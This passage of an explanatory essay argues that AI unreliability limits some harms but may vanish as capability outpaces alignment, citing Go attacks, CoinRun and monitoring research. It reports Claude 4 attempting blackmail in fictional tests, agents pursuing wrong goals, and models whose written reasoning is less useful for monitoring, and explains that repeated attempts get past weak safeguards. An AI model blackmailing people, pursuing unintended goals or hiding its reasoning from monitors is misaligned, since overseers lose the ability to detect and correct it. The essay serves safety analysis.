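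Current models may still behave well most of the time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (November 2025) judged most language models "pretty well aligned" and worried mainly about future ones. But a model that behaves well on average can still fail severely in unusual situations, just as KataGo was strong at Go but misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones.

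### Which harms does unreliability limit?

In everyday use, brittleness is mainly a hazard. The expected number of accidents is

number of uses × chance of a serious failure per use

If a system becomes ten times as reliable and people use it a hundred times as much, accidents increase tenfold. Frequent, obvious failures give people some protection, because they are less likely to rely on a system that keeps breaking. Rare failures are harder to guard against. Go programs had been superhuman for about five years before Wang and colleagues published the ring attack, and ordinary play had given people little reason to suspect such a weakness.

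The risk of deliberate misuse depends on which part of the system is unreliable. A criminal who gets one chance and cannot check the system's advice has good reason to distrust it. A hacker can run the code that a model writes, throw away what fails and ask again, so the model's mistakes only cause delays.

Weak safeguards help attackers, who can keep trying until one fails. If a safeguard fails on only 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting past it at least once. Attackers can also study a safeguard and adapt, as new attackers did against Go programs that had been defended against earlier attacks. The odd wording that gets past a safeguard may also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker, but developers cannot count on that.

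The argument that brittleness makes a system safer is most convincing for a system that pursues its own goals against human resistance. Such a system would need to act reliably for a long time in situations that people were deliberately making unfamiliar. Kutasov and colleagues judged in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. The models' unreliability at long office tasks, such as those Epoch AI set, supports that judgement.

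The Go results add a little to this reassurance by showing that a much weaker player can beat a vastly stronger one by exploiting its blind spot. Developers keep copies of their models, so they could search them for similar blind spots in advance. But Wang and colleagues' attackers played a great many games against an opponent that never changed, and losing had no consequences for them. People resisting a dangerous AI system might get only a few attempts, and the system might learn from each one.

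### If capability becomes robust before alignment

Abilities may become robust sooner than goals because feedback from the environment exposes many mistakes of ability without anyone's help. A program with a bug crashes, and a robot with a poor map hits a wall. Customers also notice incompetence quickly and pay developers to fix it. A wrong goal produces no such feedback from the environment. The CoinRun agent reached the end of the level just as it would have in training, and only the people who had moved the coin knew that it had failed.

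Better knowledge of the world can help an agent pursue a wrong goal as well as a right one. Richens and Everitt proved that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned cause and effect in its environment, but they did not prove that its goal must be the one its designers intended.

Suppose a system with a harmful goal improves from 99% to 99.99% reliability at each step of a 200-step plan. Its chance of completing the plan rises from 13% to 98%, although its goal has not changed. Ordinary progress would remove the protection that unreliability provided, without anyone deciding to give it up.

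People might also get fewer warnings. Developers now catch some bad behaviour by reading the reasoning models write before they act. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is developing methods to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

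Abilities need not outpace alignment. A model that understands people better may also better understand what its trainers meant, which could explain why so little ethical advice had such a large effect. Kutasov and colleagues tested their methods mainly on Anthropic's smaller models and do not know how well they will work on much more capable ones. Skill can also stay brittle for years after it becomes superhuman, as KataGo's did.

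The order matters because developers can learn from failures that do little damage. Claude 4 attempted blackmail in fictional tests, which led Anthropic to find a gap in its training and work to close it. If the same gap in a more reliable system first showed up in real use, people might discover it only after the system had done serious harm.
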